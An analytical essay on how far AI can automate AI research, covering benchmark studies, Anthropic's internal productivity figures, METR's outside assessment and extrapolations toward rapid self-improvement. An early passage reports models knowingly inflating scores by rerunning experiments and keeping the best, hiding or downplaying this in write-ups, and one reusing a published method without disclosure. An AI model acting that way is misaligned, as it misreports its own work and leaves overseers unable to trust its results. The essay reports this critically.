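Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project, from having the idea to deciding whether it worked. The models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on an AI chip and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

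On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its version made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Picking the best run raises the score even when a method is useless, because the best of ten runs that differ only by chance will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

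Fable 5 was the best model in Prime Intellect's test, where a fixed program checked every record. In Epoch's test, it wrote its own account of what it achieved. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests a model can be good at improving a score without being a trustworthy judge of its own research. A company using such a model would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the model saves.

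Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried the method but dropped it after several failed experiments, even though the method was known to work. Neither model matched the original result, so lack of ideas was not the only problem.

### Research graded by the original authors

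*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without an agreed score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data can handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

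The paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had no trouble with the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing their own technical problems. Of 11 colleagues asked beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

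The agents went wrong when interpreting their experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". If all six methods worked but each small test had only a 20% chance of showing it, all six tests would still fail about a quarter of the time.

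The agents could have known that something was wrong. Each had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

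Kirgis and colleagues point out that this result doesn't show whether AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. If AI is better at judging, companies could use AI reviewers to train better researchers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence, and they disclose this bias. The researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it can do in advanced AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch's test.

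### Choosing between ideas

Researchers also have to choose what to work on before they have any results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark called TASTE, in which models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers first scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs where they felt strongly about their choice, 92 in all. Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

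Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. The answers also record only which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have worked. If the researchers share a mistaken taste, a model that disagrees with them could be right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people in the same field published in 2026. The agents wrote the proposals after reading the field's papers up to the end of 2025. They came closer on general directions than on concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI's lower, especially for their chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that the agents were not simply seeing opportunities that people had missed.

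When agents also choose the research question, the results seem to be competent but unambitious. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five complete papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

### Choosing the next step

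Anthropic found more encouraging results for smaller decisions. It looked at 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

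Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made poor decisions, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already good, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these two sets represented all research decisions, more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to win at least half the time.

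The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful because the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude is becoming a better source of second opinions. But a researcher has to know when to ask for one, and an AI working alone would have to recognise when its own work is going wrong.

### A lasting bottleneck or one more skill

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never develops good research judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this work. If choosing directions is only a few per cent of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can direct many more projects.

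The argument is right about the speed-up, but Anthropic goes further and says this implies "compounding acceleration". Suppose people spend 5% of their time choosing directions. If AI does the other 95% ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 7 times as fast. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, research becomes about 17 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the overall speed-up stays below 20 times unless AI also helps with the remaining 5%. Anthropic has already seen a smaller version of this, as its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

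Incremental work also needs more judgement than the argument implies. Prime Intellect's test consisted almost entirely of small improvements, and the models that did best handled uncertain results the most carefully.

Anthropic also suggests that research judgement may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then learns, as happened with explaining jokes. Some evidence supports this, as stronger models retest their results more carefully and choose better next steps. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which leading models didn't improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou, however, reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improve substantially within ten games.

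However, people can tell immediately whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, but they may need years to find out whether a research direction was a good one. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Fable 5's poor result on TASTE fits this view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports it less directly. It found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work.

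Both views are probably right about different decisions. Researchers who judge whether a result was luck, or choose what to try next, usually find out within hours or days whether they were right, and AI companies have records of many research sessions that a model could learn from. I expect AI to get good at these decisions fairly soon. There are far fewer examples for a model to learn from of choosing which questions deserve a year of work, and models still seem to be worse at this than people.

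An AI with poor judgement could partly make up for it by trying everything, as long as experiments are quick and cheap. A-EVO Lab points out that most public demonstrations of automated research use very small models, whose experiments take minutes and cost almost nothing to repeat. At the scale of the leading models, one trial can take weeks, so an AI that chooses badly could spend most of a round of self-improvement learning that its choice was a poor one.

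## Measurements at AI companies

An AI that chooses experiments badly can still speed up a company if people choose the experiments and the AI writes the code and runs the tests. AI companies have published figures on the share of work that AI does, on uplift (how many times faster people work with AI than without it), and, in a few cases, on how fast their models improve. These figures measure different things. For example, AI could write all of a company's code without making its models improve much faster.

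### Code, surveys and shares of work

Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase until early 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. In an October securities filing, reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company put the share for September above 90%. But we can infer little about the speed of development from these shares. Compilers have long written almost all the machine code that computers run, and programmers still have plenty of work.

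Output per engineer is a more relevant measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the October filing, the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

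Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes were useful but didn't save it four years.

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading of the claim, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could work four times as fast at everything, including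 meetings and thinking. It calls that very unlikely.

Working faster doesn't necessarily increase the value of the work by as much. In a survey published in May 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

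Even these answers may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That result concerned older models and people with less practice, but it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised a previous Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

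Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models did the rating, and Claude led the work under human supervision. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI developers regularly publish this share, along with how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents.

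If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Anthropic would finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. Claude actually takes some time, but it also helps people with the other 74%. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level itself. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated this rise and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than what Claude has already taken on.

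Tom's Hardware notes that the figures Anthropic gave in June were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic therefore had a reason to look productive. But it also publishes caveats that make the figures less impressive, so this incentive is more a reason to want outside checks than to dismiss the figures.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the 8-fold figure implies about research. In the simplest version of the argument, a researcher's total output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, then

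uplift = M^β

This assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa set β at one half, so 8 times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

Kwa found that when code output rises 8-fold, the answer barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers who can code faster will spend more of their time on other things. To produce 8 times as much code in less time, they must have become much more than 8 times as fast at coding. If code is a good replacement, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. These effects almost cancel out. This is a coincidence, because they cancel exactly only when output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

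With the 45-fold figure, they no longer cancel. The last column applies Kwa's equations to it.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed implied by 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor replacement) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
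| 2 (good replacement) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The newer 45-fold figure therefore gives a less certain answer than the earlier, smaller one. It is compatible with an uplift anywhere from about 4 to 12, even assuming the code is as good as it used to be. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how much time its researchers now spend on code.

Kwa gives several reasons even the 8-fold figure could be misleading. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the estimated uplift to around 2. AI may also help most with code that hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. And researchers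 may write more code partly because it has become more fun.

Kwa's best guess was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The argument is still more informative than the raw line count because its assumptions are explicit and some are easy to check with company data.

An uplift of 2.5 or more is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall progress, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress only 1.77 times, and doubling the rate takes an uplift of about 3.5.

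### METR's assessment

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic still said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). In the unpublished version, however, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

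METR obtained these figures during the most thorough outside check so far. Its staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full time, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

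METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

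The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa adds that most of these fit about equally well. So the benchmarks alone can't rule out that progress has barely sped up.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

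Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. In a made-up example, Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and the industry's by 13.6, and both now rise by 19. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one for Anthropic but only 1.4 times for the industry.

The unreleased models that followed Mythos also lie above the old trend, which a lasting change explains better than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos.

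METR then asked how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and could now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

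This disagreement gives some support to Salvaggio's objection to the word "self", since the index measures the whole company's progress. METR tried to separate Claude's part from the rest with its 80% figure. If that figure is right, most of the speed-up comes from AI, mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers had seen early "signs of life".

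Readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80%, because Anthropic removed the reasons from the published report. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

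METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

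METR's finding carries some weight because it surprised people who had studied the question. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

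### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
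2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, the uplift to labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need a larger uplift just to maintain it.
4. The uplift today may therefore be about 10 times.

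Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way.

The first step is sound if training compute stayed on its old path, as METR believes. Suppose algorithms and compute each contributed 5 points of progress a year, for a total of 10. To double the total to 20 while compute still contributes 5, algorithms must contribute 15, 3 times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, they would need to speed up 2.5 times.

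However, the result is very sensitive to the starting figure, because the calculation enlarges the speed-up and then squares it. The table is based on the assumptions that algorithms and compute used to contribute equally and that the whole speed-up comes from AI, and it leaves out the harder ideas.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required uplift to labour |
|---|---|---|
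| 1.1 times (METR's lowest alternative) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (METR's main analysis) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times (METR's highest alternative) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If AI caused only 80% of the increase in the third row, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the required uplift falls from 7.8 to about 6. An uplift of 10 is therefore a reasonable central guess if progress has really doubled, but METR's data also fit an uplift much smaller or more than twice as large.

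The equal weights in the second step are also a guess. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, speeding up algorithms by 2.5 to 3 times requires an uplift of about 5 to 7 instead of 6 to 9. If the weight on labour is only one-third, as companies' spending on computing power suggests, the uplift would have to be 16 to 27. Faster growth in the supply of chips for experiments would lower all these figures, but METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish how that supply has grown.

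Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. People answered with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. They were also rating their speed at their own tasks, and in METR's survey the gain in value was only about half to two-thirds of the gain in speed. At the same ratio, a 12-fold gain in speed would be a gain in value of about 6 to 8 times. That is still large, and larger than Kwa's estimate for the spring, which covered weaker models and counted only their help with code.

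### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends almost entirely on how much each advance speeds up further progress.

In the following made-up example, progress starts at twice the old pace. The pace then either stays constant, doubles each time the company makes the progress that used to take two years, or doubles each time it makes the progress that used to take one year.

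| Years' worth of old progress | Months needed at a steady pace | Months if the pace doubles every two years' worth | Months if the pace doubles every year's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 36 | 21 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 60 | 23.3 | just under 12 |

In the last column, any amount of progress takes at most a year, so the column fits a forecast of superintelligence within a year almost regardless of how much progress superintelligence requires. The evidence from Anthropic looks more like the previous column, since the company's pace doubled over a year in which it made about two years' worth of progress. Even that comparison is generous, because METR thinks factors other than AI caused much of the initial speed-up.

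Both accelerating columns also assume that harder ideas, a shortage of chips and the time each round takes never offset the growing uplift. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes a faster pace in 2027 quite plausible, but it is weaker support for the extrapolation, which assumes that the bottlenecks still won't offset the uplift as progress becomes tens of times as fast as it used to be.

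### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In April 2026, well before METR's assessment, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several curves, such as a straight line and one that steepens over time, to four measures of AI capability. It then tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress can therefore speed up because of a new kind of model, even if AI did little of the research.

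Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are hard to find. Google's clearest figure is AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, which covers a single component. OpenAI's automated research intern shows what kind of task the company can delegate, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is the best available indication that other companies have sped up less than Anthropic, or started from a faster pace.

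Industry-wide figures can show acceleration even when no company has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd illustrates this with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Similarly, the best available models can start to improve faster only because a fast-improving company has taken the lead.

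METR's *Notes* describe two projects that avoid depending on company data by using public records of research. One classifies contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, as the work of people or AI agents. In the other, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush track discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have made them more frequent.

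Such records are useful because anyone can check them, and a contest with a fixed goal shows whether a contribution helped. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people look for them. If twice as many people enter a contest and records fall twice as fast, AI may have contributed nothing. The contest also covers a small part of AI research, and records become harder to beat as they approach the best possible time. Progress in the speedrun could therefore slow down while progress at AI companies speeds up, or the reverse.

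### A doubled pace or a rising one

As Ord points out, the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Anthropic's figures for the length of software tasks its models can complete are an example.

| | Claude Opus 3, March 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year later | Claude Opus 4.6, another year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task for a person | 4 minutes | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |
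| Gain over the previous model, in minutes | – | 86 | 630 |
| Gain over the previous model, in doublings | – | 4.5 | 3 |

The second gain is more than seven times as large as the first in minutes but a third smaller in doublings, so progress across the same three models looks like either rapid acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the unit. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic reports that, over a longer period, the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to four.

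A scale in doublings is better for checking whether a percentage growth rate is rising, while a scale in minutes may be closer to what matters if long tasks are worth more. The ideal scale for self-improvement would measure how much research a model gets done, but nobody has such a scale.

A straight line on Epoch's index means exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency, because each doubling adds about the same number of points. When the line becomes twice as steep and stays straight, efficiency doubles in half the time, and the doubling time then stays about the same. If the index curved upwards, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

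METR's figure compares the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope since, so it doesn't show whether the pace jumped to 1.9 times the old one and stayed there or has been climbing. A pace that started at 1.4 times the old one and climbed steadily to 2.4 times after a year would also average 1.9 times over that year, but at that rate it would reach 3.4 times after two years.

| Points gained after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
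|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled but steady pace | 9.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 38 |
| Rising pace | 8.3 | 19 | 32.3 | 48 |

The two never differ by more than about a point during the first year, which is too little to notice with noisy scores, and they are identical at the end of it. After two years they are 10 points apart.

The public data are much stronger evidence that the pace has increased than that it keeps increasing. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, which hints at a continuing rise, but a change that small could easily be noise. Code per engineer and the share of work that Claude leads have grown much more steeply, but they measure how much work AI does, which may not determine how fast the models improve.

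AI's contribution could also grow while the overall pace of progress stays the same. Suppose that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before in both late 2025 and late 2026, and that AI accounted for 30% of the increase in 2025 and 80% in 2026. AI's contribution would have grown from 0.27 to 0.72 times the old pace, but a chart of the index would still show a straight line. To detect this, METR would have to estimate AI's share separately for each period, and it has published an estimate only for October 2026.
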